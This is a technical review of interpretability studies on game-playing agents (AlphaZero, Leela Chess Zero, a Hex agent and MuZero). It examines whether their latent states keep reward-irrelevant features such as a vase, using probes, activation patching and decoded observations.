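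To find promising positions, they went through AlphaZero's games and kept those in which two versions of the network disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, a gap at which the stronger player would expect to score about 61%. From such a position, AlphaZero's tree search produces a preferred continuation and many inferior ones. Schut and colleagues passed the positions in both kinds of continuation through the network and recorded the activations, zₜ⁺ for the preferred continuation at depth t and zₜ⁻ for an inferior one. They then solved

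minimise ‖v‖₁ such that vᵀzₜ⁺ ≥ vᵀzₜ⁻ for every depth t up to T

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, the same sparsity penalty as in the concept probes. (A vector consisting entirely of zeros also satisfies these inequalities, so a working version has to demand some margin.) The constraints require the concept to be more present throughout the preferred continuation. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that a plan avoids, such as the loss of a piece. This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that any local minimum is also a global one and that standard software can find it.

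A single pair of continuations places few constraints on a vector with thousands of entries. The researchers therefore added inferior continuations that branch off after one move, two moves and so on, which makes v less likely to mix several ideas.

They chose which layers to search by comparing how many dimensions the latent states spanned in AlphaZero's games and in human games, using 17,184 positions from each. In layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the latent states spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy output, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw inputs spanned slightly fewer dimensions for AlphaZero's games than for human games (728 against 730), so a wider variety of input positions does not explain the difference.

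Most of the resulting vectors were of little interest, and Schut and colleagues removed them with two filters.

**Teachability.** For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions where the preferred continuation satisfies the vector's constraints. The student was the latest saved copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes to match the final network's move probabilities, then measured how often the two networks chose the same move on the rest. For comparison, they also trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate vectors. For the concepts shown in the paper, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that self-play would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach.

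**Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from the k main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from the k main directions in human games. A vector passed if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k tested. This removed a further 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates after both filters.

### Why this method would miss the vase

Schut and colleagues ignore pairs of continuations with similar values and visit counts because they consider the choice between them arbitrary. This makes sense for finding strong chess ideas. In the vase corridor, however, continuations through the straight step and the careful step have the same value, so this filter would discard the comparison needed to isolate the vase.

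The later steps would also tend to exclude the vase. Giving the vase weight in another concept's vector raises ‖v‖₁ without helping to satisfy a constraint, unless the vase correlates with something useful. And if the vase makes no difference to the final network's moves, a student that learns to track it will not agree with that network more often. The concepts that remain are those that change play, so finding no reward-irrelevant features among them would not show whether the latent state contains any.

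The vase could still pass the filters if it affected the network's moves, even though it never affected reward. Separately trained copies of AlphaZero developed strong and opposite preferences between two roughly equal replies to the Ruy Lopez. If a network had formed a similar preference for stepping carefully whenever the vase was intact, the search might visit the careful step much more often, and a student could learn the habit.

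### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to find AlphaZero's move in puzzles made from prototypes, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers gave the players no names or descriptions of the concepts. Each player worked on three or four of the 13 concepts tested, and the selection differed from player to player.

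| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Reported change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 |

The last row is slightly inconsistent, because 7 of 15 would be a gain of 9 points, whereas a gain of 6 corresponds to 7 of 16. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

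In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This prepares a queen sacrifice that leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it isn't. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

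Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's answers may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. All four players studied the solutions, so there was no untaught group for comparison. Even a much larger study would test whether the concepts help people find AlphaZero's moves, not whether AlphaZero's own choices depend on the corresponding directions in its latent state.

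### Dead cells in Hex

Research on the board game Hex offers a closer comparison between what a network represents and what it does. Two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two edges of the board with an unbroken chain wins. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Charles Lovering, Jessica Zosa Forde and colleagues at Brown University studied a publicly available AlphaZero-style agent for a 9 × 9 board at 21 points in its training. They chose nine concepts that people teach to new players. The simplest is the bridge, a pair of pieces that can still connect if the opponent blocks one of the two ways to join them.

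For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards and trained linear probes on every layer to detect the concept. As a control, they shuffled the cells of each board with a fixed random permutation, which preserves the information but makes no sense as a Hex position. The score, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on real boards minus its accuracy on shuffled ones.

They then built 100 boards per concept to test behaviour. On most of these, the agent wins if it plays the moves that the concept calls for and loses otherwise. By the end of training, it could use all the concepts tested this way to win. The complete agent, with tree search, began to pass these tests before the network alone did, and probe accuracy started to rise later still. One would expect this order, since the network trains to imitate the search.

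The results were worse for dead cells, the most relevant concept here. A cell is dead if it cannot affect who wins, whichever player fills it. The behavioural test checked whether the agent avoided playing in dead cells as it continued playing against itself. At the end of training, it still played in them in 25% of the tests, and probes detected dead cells less well than other concepts. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent gains nothing by avoiding a wasted move when the outcome would be the same either way.

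Once a dead cell is full, the colour of the piece in it is strictly reward-irrelevant. It is also a side-effect feature, because the agent can choose to fill the cell itself. But the probes tested whether a board contained a dead cell, which is mildly useful to know, and not which colour occupied it. A direct test would probe each layer for the colour of the pieces in filled dead cells and compare the scores with those for cells that still matter.

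The network would probably still represent the cell's colour in such a test. A cell that is dead in one position is live in many others, so the network generally needs to represent its colour. Erasing the colour only when the cell is dead would gain the network nothing and would require it to recognise dead cells reliably. A network may therefore keep a feature that is irrelevant at the moment because the feature matters elsewhere in training. This reason would not apply to a vase that never mattered in training.

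The researchers acknowledge a gap in the study. They compared probe scores and behaviour concept by concept, but did not show that the agent plays badly on the particular boards where a probe fails. They also did not alter the latent state to see whether the moves changed.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did intervene on the network. They studied a version of Leela Chess Zero that uses a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The transformer keeps a separate vector for each square of the board and passes information between these vectors through components called attention heads. The researchers switched off the tree search to test whether the network alone considers future moves.

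Leela normally receives earlier positions as well as the current one, but Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to use only the current position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses this retrained network and describes its performance as equivalent to the original's. This suggests that, after slight retraining, a network can do without the position history, which is one of the near-redundant inputs to AlphaZero that nobody probed.

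The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network could not. In each puzzle, the player to move has a single winning move, the opponent replies, and the player then makes another move, which the researchers call the third move.

Jenner and colleagues mainly used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a corrupted copy with a small change, such as one missing piece. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the vector for one square in one layer with the corresponding vector from the corrupted copy. If this makes the network much less likely to choose the right move, the original vector contained information the network was using. To avoid measuring simple pattern recognition, they chose corruptions that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.

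They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the weight for this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. Of the network's 360 heads, 22 follow the movements of knights, 27 those of bishops and 29 those of rooks. Blocking the relevant heads from carrying information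 away from the third move's destination reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. These puzzles continued beyond the third move, so that the move had consequences left to work out.

Given the first move's destination, a probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same type of probe on an untrained network. Together with the interventions, this is stronger evidence than any available for the AlphaZero concepts, because the probe shows that the future move can be read from the network and the interventions show that the network's choice depends on information stored at that move's destination.

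However, the puzzles are a selected group. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the two moves land on different squares. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions or compares alternative lines.

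Their results for the opponent's reply illustrate how such an intervention could miss a reward-irrelevant feature. Patching the squares involved in the reply had no comparable effect. They suggest this may be because hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. If so, the network could represent the reply in full and patching would still have little effect.

### Later work on look-ahead

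*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extends the original findings and reports that Leela processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this varies greatly from position to position. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the interpretation that the network has learned a general algorithm or a form of reasoning. The results of the interventions would be hard to explain if the network ignored future moves altogether, but they don't show how general the mechanism is.

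*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets". It argues that learned priors, meaning general preferences about which moves are likely to be good, can override the look-ahead. A network may therefore compute the right continuation internally and still play a different move. The evidence for Go is weaker. The same paper mentions an analysis of intermediate predictions in Leela Zero, a superhuman Go program, but notes that the analysis measured only how far those predictions diverged.

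## MuZero: latent trajectories and decoded observations

AlphaZero's search has the complete board at every node, but MuZero's search has only unrolled latent states beyond the root. To foresee that it will break a vase, MuZero must represent the vase in the unrolled latent states as well as in the one encoded from the observation. Researchers have examined both kinds of state by plotting them and by decoding them back into boards and screens.

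### Mountain Car in four numbers

Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Two numbers, position and velocity, fully describe the car's state, and the reward depends only on when it reaches the goal. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on this problem with a latent state of just four numbers, small enough to plot with little loss of information.

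De Vries and colleagues passed a grid of positions and velocities through the encoder and used principal component analysis to project the resulting latent states onto three dimensions. They preferred this linear method because nonlinear projections can distort how the states relate to one another. At the start of training, the latent states almost overlapped, but they gradually spread out to fill the available space. Near the end of training, the grid was still recognisable in the projection as a curved sheet, compressed in some places and stretched in others. The researchers conclude that MuZero had largely recovered the true state space, although no term in its loss required this.

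The result is less surprising than it sounds because the encoder received position and velocity as input and only had to preserve them. The loss strongly favored keeping both, since together they determine the value. For example, a car halfway up the slope may be about to reach the goal or roll back, depending on its velocity. Because both features are useful, though unrewarded, recovering them doesn't show what MuZero does with features that don't affect reward. The same plots could have tested this if the input had included a third feature, such as an air temperature that drifts at random.

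The plots also show an effect of how MuZero scales its latent states. After each pass through the encoder or the dynamics network, it applies

s_scaled = (s − min s) / (max s − min s)

where the minimum and maximum are over the entries of the vector s. For example, (0.2, −1.4, 2.6, 0.6) becomes (0.4, 0, 1, 0.5). One entry is always 0 and another is always 1, which explains why de Vries and colleagues found so many values at these two extremes. They remark that this probably reduces the latent state's effective degrees of freedom. With four entries, the reduction is severe, since only two can vary once the 0 and the 1 are in place. Mountain Car's true state also has two numbers, so a continuous extra feature such as temperature would have had to compete with position and velocity for space. A yes-or-no feature could still have affected which entries were 0 and 1. In MuZero's Atari networks,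 with thousands of entries, the scaling costs almost nothing.

De Vries and colleagues coloured the states by value and found that states with high and low values, which are often neighbours in the true state space, lie on opposite sides of the latent projection. The researchers describe this as grouping states that are dynamically close, meaning that the car can get from one to the other in a few steps. They also point out that in Mountain Car such states have similar values anyway, because there is one starting region and one goal. The plot therefore doesn't show whether the encoder has learned how the car moves or has only sorted states by value. The difference matters for a vase, because an encoder that sorts only by value would put the intact and the broken vase in the same place.

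### Encoded and unrolled trajectories diverge

De Vries and colleagues then traced a successful run through the latent space in two ways. They produced one path by encoding every real observation, and the other by encoding only the starting observation and unrolling the dynamics network with the same actions. The paths would coincide if the dynamics network predicted what the encoder would produce, but the unrolled path went through a completely different region, and this happened repeatedly across experiments.

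MuZero's loss allows this because it scores only the reward, value and policy predicted at each unrolled step and has no term comparing the unrolled latent state with the encoded one. If the latent space is large enough, the network can use one region for encoded states and another for unrolled ones. De Vries and colleagues worry that this wastes data, because what the network learns in one region may not carry over to the other.

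They tried two remedies, each an extra term in the loss with a weight ω:

- **A contrastive term**, ‖encoder(oₜ₊ₖ) − unrolled stateₜ₊ₖ‖², penalises the distance between the two latent states for the same moment. The researchers blocked this term from changing the encoder's later outputs, so it pulls the unrolled path towards the encoded one and not the other way round.
- **A decoder term**, ‖oₜ₊ₖ − decoder(unrolled stateₜ₊ₖ)‖², requires the unrolled latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the real observation.

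Both remedies brought the paths closer together, and the contrastive term had the larger effect. Their effect on performance depended on the task. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and receives frequent rewards, plain MuZero solved the task in about 75% of runs, and neither remedy reliably helped. In Mountain Car, both sped up learning, the contrastive term more so, but plain MuZero eventually performed as well. De Vries and colleagues suggest that extra loss terms help most when rewards are rare and the ordinary loss provides little guidance.

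They also tested the agents "blindfolded", giving them a real observation only every so many steps and making them rely on unrolling in between. All the Mountain Car agents still solved the task with one observation every 10 steps, although training had unrolled only three steps. With fewer observations, performance declined for every agent except one, a version with the contrastive term and a four-dimensional latent state, which could go 200 steps without an observation. Although these results come from a single run of each version, they show that an unrolled latent state can differ from the one the encoder would produce and still be good enough to act on.

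The divergence makes it harder to test whether MuZero's latent states represent a vase. A probe fitted to encoded latent states may fail on unrolled ones even if the information is there, because the dynamics network stores it differently. Researchers would need to fit a separate probe to the unrolled states before concluding that unrolling has erased a feature.

### A theory of learning from costs alone

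Mountain Car is one small example, but there is a class of problems for which researchers can prove what a latent state learned from rewards will contain. In linear quadratic Gaussian control, the state x changes linearly, the controller sees only a noisy linear measurement y, and the aim is to minimise a quadratic cost, which plays the part of negative reward:

x′ = Ax + Bu + w,  y = Cx + v,  cost = xᵀQx + uᵀRu

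Here u is the control, and w and v are random noise. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that never predicts the measurements. It applies random controls and, at each moment, collects the recent measurements and controls into a vector h. It then fits a quadratic function, hᵀNh + b, to the cost accumulated over the next few steps, excluding the part due to the controls. Factoring N into MᵀM gives an encoder, z = Mh, and ‖z‖² predicts the accumulated cost up to a constant. The method then learns how z changes, either by fitting the transitions directly or, as in MuZero, by predicting future costs, and computes a controller from the result.

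Tian and colleagues prove that with enough data from a single run, both versions come close to the best possible encoder and controller, so predicting costs can be enough to recover the whole state that a controller needs. Their guarantee covers tasks that continue indefinitely under fixed dynamics. An earlier part of the work, by Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) under the same title, covers fixed-length tasks whose dynamics may change over time. *Toward Understanding State Representation Learning in MuZero* (2023), a conference paper, presented the MuZero-style analysis.

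The proof assumes that every direction in the state space affects the accumulated cost. Suppose that the cost is the square of a position p, and that the next position is 0.9p + 0.1q, where q is the velocity. With no noise or control, the cost over two steps is p² + (0.9p + 0.1q)². Velocity is not penalized directly, but it affects this sum, so it satisfies the assumption, as a useful but unrewarded feature should. If the state instead contains p and a number y that affects neither the cost nor the position, the two-step cost is p² + (0.9p)² = 1.81p². This does not depend on y, so the assumption fails.

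The theorem excludes such a y, but we can infer what the method would do with one. The costs carry no information about y, so the fitted N would carry none either, apart from estimation error, and z would omit the vase. A neural network trained on the same costs could still represent it, because the network's loss does not penalise extra information. The theory shows that learning from costs can find everything relevant to cost, but not that MuZero's networks keep only that information.

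Tian and colleagues also identify a problem, which they call coordinate misalignment, that resembles the divergence in Mountain Car. The latent states (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same squared length, 25, so the predicted cost is the same for both. More generally, rotating all the latent states leaves the costs unchanged, so a dynamics model trained only to predict costs one step ahead may produce latent states that are rotated relative to the encoder's. Tian and colleagues recommend predicting several steps ahead or aligning the coordinates explicitly. De Vries and colleagues trained on three unrolled steps and still saw the paths separate, so predicting several steps ahead is evidently not always enough for a neural network.

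### Decoding boards and screens

Atari screens contain more than Mountain Car's two numbers, including some details that a player could ignore. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, which they revised in 2025, trained MuZero together with a decoder on five games: Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row, on a 15 × 15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They used the loss

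loss = MuZero's loss + λ_d · (decoder loss) + λ_c · (consistency loss)

The decoder loss compares the decoded observation with the real one, and the consistency loss pulls unrolled latent states towards encoded ones. For the board games, the researchers set λ_d to 1 and λ_c to 0. For the Atari games, they set λ_d to 25, to make the decoder learn the more complicated images, and λ_c to 1. During training, they unrolled the model for five steps and applied the decoder loss to the encoded latent state and each of the five unrolled ones.

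To find out whether the decoder changed how well MuZero played, they also trained a version of each agent without it.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo) | 1088.74 | 1000.00 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1048.96 | 1000.00 |
| Breakout (average return) | 358.90 | 383.17 |
| Ms. Pacman (average return) | 4528.70 | 3732.80 |
| Pong (average return) | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The Elo ratings come from 200 games against the version without a decoder. A lead of 89 points corresponds to scoring about 62%. Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder has no significant effect overall. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues likewise found that training MuZero's model to reconstruct observations did not change the overall pattern of their results. However, agents that play about equally well can still have different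 latent states, as the vase corridor illustrates.

Guei and colleagues compared real observations with decoded ones after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 unrolled steps. They present these comparisons as images.

| Game | Decoded from the encoded latent state | Decoded after unrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Stones accurate | Accurate for a few steps, blurred by 20 |
| Gomoku | Mostly accurate, with some faint stones in the wrong places | Accurate for a few steps, blurred by 20 |
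| Breakout | Ball missing | Paddle, bricks and score can blur |
| Ms. Pacman | Moving objects unclear | Pacman, ghosts and score can blur |
| Pong | Ball blurred | Ball and score can blur |

In the Atari games, mistakes increase with the number of steps and are worst for small moving objects. The researchers also projected whole games onto a plane. For the board games, the decoded trajectory stayed close to the real one even when they unrolled the model from the opening position to the end without new observations. For the Atari games, it stayed close over five steps, the length used in training, but not over a whole game.

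They then measured the errors in the decoded observations, latent states, policies and values, and in Atari also the rewards, for 500 recent games and 500 games from early in training. The errors generally grew with unrolling but levelled off in some cases, such as Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where this happened after about 100 steps. Errors were generally larger for the early games, which contain situations that the final agent no longer reaches. In the images decoded from these games' latent states, faint stones appeared on the boards, and bricks, ghosts and the ball in Pong were blurred or missing. Whether an object can be decoded therefore depends on both the object and how familiar the scene is.

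The decoded Breakout images lack the ball, but the latent state almost certainly contains its position in a form that the policy network can use. The agent has to hit the ball to score, and it averages about 359 points with a policy whose only input is the latent state. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) describes a likely reason for the omission. A reconstruction loss usually averages over all pixels, so a decoder can achieve a low loss by reproducing only the easy parts of an image. The ball covers a few of the 9,216 pixels in Breakout's 96 × 96 image.

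### The score on the screen

The score display is the closest thing to a reward-irrelevant feature in these five games. In Breakout, the remaining bricks already show how far the game has progressed, so changing only the digits would hardly affect future rewards. In Pong, however, a game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the score shows how many more points either side can win.

The agent's actions can change both the score and the state of a vase, but the score should be easier to predict. Every increase in the agent's score coincides with a reward, which MuZero has to predict anyway, while breaking a vase produces no reward. A dynamics network that carried the current total forward could update it by adding the predicted rewards.

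Guei and colleagues report that the scores tend to blur after unrolling in all three Atari games. Pacman, the ghosts and the ball in Pong also blur, even though they matter for playing well and the scores don't. Blurring seems to depend on an object's size and how much it changes at least as much as on its relevance. The digits blurred even though the decoder loss, with a weight of 25, explicitly trained the dynamics network to keep them legible over five steps.

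Breakout allows a better comparison because its screen shows the number of remaining lives in the same kind of digits as the score. If the lives stayed legible during unrolling while the score blurred, relevance to reward would be a plausible explanation. The comparison works only if an episode continues after the agent loses a life. Some training set-ups end the episode then, which makes the number of lives irrelevant too. Guei and colleagues have published their trained models and decoders, so other researchers could make this comparison without training an agent.

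### How search copes with the errors

Guei and colleagues investigated how MuZero plays so well despite the blurred images by decoding the latent states inside a Gomoku search tree. The decoded boards were clear for legal positions but blurred when the search had placed a stone on an occupied square or continued after the end of the game, neither of which happens in real play. MuZero's search has no access to the rules that determine when a game is over, so it often continues past the end, especially when the game is nearly over or the search uses many simulations.

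The predicted values remained reliable in many of these cases. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but the value still favoured Black. Over 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about 10 steps beyond the end of the game. An unrolled latent state can thus lose much of the information about the board but retain the game's result. Value equivalence permits this, so good planning is weak evidence that a model predicts the rest of the scene correctly.

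Averaging also helps, because the search judges a move by the mean of many predicted values, and errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if the true value is 0.5 throughout, predictions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6 still average to exactly 0.5. Guei and colleagues compared averages of unrolled values with averages of values from encoded latent states over 1, 15 and 30 steps. In Go, the error was much smaller for 15 or 30 steps than for one. In Gomoku, it levelled off at around 0.2. Averaging made no difference in Pong, where the errors stayed within a narrow range but were consistently biased in one direction.

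They relate this to a theorem about tree search, which says that the search settles on the best action as the number of simulations grows. If each predicted value equals the true value μ plus an error δ, the mean over n simulations is

μ + (δ₁ + … + δₙ)/n

and the theorem still holds if the second term shrinks towards zero. A consistent error in one direction would not shrink, as Pong illustrates, so the argument describes when search can tolerate a poor model and does not guarantee that it will. Extra search did hurt in some games. Beyond 400 simulations per move, Go and Gomoku improved further and Pong stayed the same, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the number reached the thousands.

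Another part of the explanation is that a trained MuZero often performs almost as well without search. Hamrick and colleagues tested variants of MuZero in eight environments, scoring them from 0% for a random policy to 100% for the full agent. Agents that used search throughout training but not in the final test reached a median of 90.3%. Much of the benefit of search comes during training, when it improves the policy that the network imitates and the data it learns from. The trained policy can then play well without looking far ahead.

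None of this would correct a wrong prediction about a vase, because the search averages values and the vase does not affect them. If the dynamics network wrongly predicts that the vase will survive a step straight ahead, more simulations will repeat the error, and nothing the search computes will reveal it.

### Decoders that cannot change the agent

The main limitation of Guei and colleagues' study is that they trained the decoder jointly with the agent. The reconstruction loss updated the encoder and the dynamics network as well as the decoder, so it could have added details to the latent state that plain MuZero would leave out. The images show what a latent state can hold when the model is trained to reconstruct observations, which is closer to how Dreamer is trained than to how MuZero is.

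Their own tests of different weights are consistent with this concern. In Breakout, decoded images were mostly wrong with λ_d at 15 or below and much better at 25 or above. But a larger λ_d also makes the decoder learn faster, so this improvement doesn't prove that the latent state contained more information. Adding the consistency loss also made the images markedly clearer. In Go, the decoded boards were clear at every weight. The only errors, which appeared when λ_d was below 1, were misplaced stones in a ko, a local fight where the rules forbid an immediate recapture that would repeat the position.

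Anand and colleagues avoided the problem by attaching an image decoder to an otherwise standard MuZero agent and blocking its errors from reaching the rest of the network, so the decoder could learn from the latent state without influencing it. They compared this agent with one whose latent state was also trained by an image-reconstruction loss, using Chaser and Climber, two of the 16 games in Procgen, which has randomly generated levels. For both agents, they examined images decoded from the current latent state and from one unrolled five steps ahead.

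In Chaser, the plain agent's latent state recorded the precise position of the player's character only for the current step, while the agent with the reconstruction loss could predict it over several steps. Anand and colleagues found the plain agent's result somewhat surprising, because the character's position matters for the task and a value-equivalent model should keep it. They suggest that rewards alone may be too weak a signal for learning even the relevant dynamics in complex, varied environments. The reconstruction loss also raised the average normalised score on unfamiliar levels from 0.50 to 0.57. Part of the difference between the decoded images may come from the decoders, since only the agent with the reconstruction loss had an additional penalty for the worst pixel. Even so, if plain MuZero cannot predict its own character's precise position over five steps, there is little reason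 to expect it to predict what happens to an object that does not affect reward, such as a vase.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, froze the parameters of trained agents and fitted a decoder to reconstruct the screen from their latent states. Their agent, EfficientZero, is a version of MuZero with three changes: a consistency loss, a different way of predicting rewards, and a correction for outdated training data. They compared the complete agent with one that lacked the consistency loss, which is close to plain MuZero but keeps the other two changes. The decoder reconstructed the screen well from the encoded latent states of both agents, but it recovered the basic image from unrolled latent states only for the agent with the consistency loss.

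The good reconstructions from encoded latent states are the best evidence here that an encoder trained mainly on rewards, values and policies keeps much of what is visible. That agent's loss did not require it to reconstruct observations, and the decoder was trained afterward, so it did not affect what the encoder kept. The encoder reduces 96 × 96 × 12 input numbers to 6 × 6 × 64, or 2,304, which leaves ample room for details that don't affect reward. But Ye and colleagues did not fit a decoder to an untrained encoder for comparison, so we can't tell from their images whether training removed some details or left most of the input intact.

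The poor reconstructions from unrolled latent states are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues describe a decoder that learns to recover observations from encoded latent states, and they attribute the poor reconstructions to a shift between encoded and unrolled states. De Vries and colleagues saw the same divergence in Mountain Car. If the unrolled states lie in a region the decoder was not trained on, it would fail whether or not they still contained the information. A second decoder, trained on the unrolled states, would show whether they did.

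In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) trained MuZero on Skyjo, a card game in which players try to end with a low total and many cards lie face down. Haile then fitted linear probes to the frozen agent's encoded latent states from 44,179 decisions in 150 games. For the standard agent, the probes predicted the number of face-down cards with an R² of 0.748 and the sum of the visible cards with an R² of 0.477. They predicted the sum of the face-down cards no better than guessing the average would. Haile concludes that the standard agent discards this hidden information, but the result may instead reflect a problem with the probe. The average card in the deck is worth about 5, so the number of face-down cards, which the probes could predict, should already give a rough estimate of their sum.

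These features all help a player to win. The probes also predicted the number of cards left in the deck, which probably has little effect on who wins, because a deck of 150 cards should rarely run out with two players. The R² for this prediction was between about 0.71 and 0.77 for the standard agent and the two variants Haile tested. But the deck shrinks as a round goes on, so a latent state that recorded only the stage of the round would allow a similar prediction.

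## MuZero: predictions for actions it would not choose

Researchers mostly produced the decoded boards and screens described so far by unrolling MuZero's model with actions that an agent had really taken. To choose between the straight and the careful step past the vase, an agent has to predict what follows from each. But it may have taken one of them almost every time in training, in which case its data contain little about the other. A study by He and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and published in revised form in 2024, tested how well MuZero predicts the rewards of actions it rarely takes.

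### Errors in predicted reward

He and colleagues used three environments without randomness: Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright; Lunar Lander, where it fires engines to land a spacecraft; and Breakout. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, although their table of settings lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. They saved copies of each agent throughout training.

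Take a state and a sequence of h actions. Let rₖ be the reward that the environment gives at step k, and ûₖ the reward that MuZero predicts after encoding the starting state and unrolling the same actions. The value prediction error is

| Σₖ₌₀ʰ⁻¹ γᵏrₖ − Σₖ₌₀ʰ⁻¹ γᵏûₖ |

This formula leaves out the value network, so it tests only the encoder and the dynamics network. In Cart Pole, for example, each step with the pole up earns a reward of 1. If the pole falls after five steps of an eight-action sequence, the true total is 5, ignoring the discount. A model that predicts the pole will stay up for all eight steps gives a total of 8, an error of 3.

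To score a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged the difference between the true and predicted totals over the sequences the policy would produce, then took the absolute value of the average. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel, so a model can have a low error for a policy even when its predictions for many individual sequences are inaccurate.

Jinke He and colleagues first tested MuZero's models on the behaviour policy, which should be the easiest case because it produced the training data. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with the horizon, even though no horizon exceeded the number of steps unrolled in training (ten for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five for Breakout). They conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for this policy.

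The loss itself can also be at fault. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that minimising the value term of MuZero's loss does not always give the correct values. The proof uses a loss of the form

E[(f − g)²] + Cov(f, g)

where g is the correct function and f the learned one. The covariance term rewards shrinking f towards zero. If g is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the correct answer f = g has a loss of 1, but f = 0.75g has a loss of only 0.875. This argument needs some randomness, so it probably does not explain the errors in He and colleagues' deterministic environments.

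He and colleagues next evaluated all 256 sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and every sequence of four actions in the other two environments. They ranked the sequences from each state by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them, then averaged the errors at each rank. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three environments and at every stage of training they examined. This pattern seemed to strengthen as training went on, possibly because the behaviour policy was settling on fewer actions.

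Lack of data may not be the whole explanation. The action sequences that a well-trained Cart Pole agent is likely to choose keep the pole up and earn a reward of 1 at every step. A model that had learned only to predict 1 would be right about all of these sequences and wrong about the unlikely ones that topple the pole. The ranking cannot distinguish this model from one that has learned the physics only for familiar actions, because neither would predict the fall.

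Many of the unlikely sequences are ones no sensible policy would choose, so He and colleagues tested each saved model on the policies the same agent followed at other stages of training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This matters for learning because a model that cannot evaluate a better policy accurately gives the search little help in finding it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over five steps. With a horizon of 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three environments and the mismatch between stages was more pronounced.

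### How the policy prior guides the search

MuZero can still plan with such a model because its search does not treat all actions equally. The policy network assigns each action a probability P(a), called the policy prior. At each position in the search tree, the search follows the action with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the action's estimated value, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries at that position. The factor c is about 1.25 in searches of ordinary size. The second term is proportional to the prior and is larger for actions that the search has seldom tried.

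He et al. compared this search with a "free search" that gives every action the same prior. To make the outcome depend on the dynamics network, they estimated the values at the ends of branches with random rollouts in the learned model instead of the value network. They then ran the same searches with the environment's true dynamics.

| | Free search with the learned model | Search guided by the prior, with the learned model |
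|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent after some training, but far less well than with the true dynamics | With enough simulations, beats the policy network alone |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | With enough simulations, beats the policy network alone |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations, but never beats the policy network alone |

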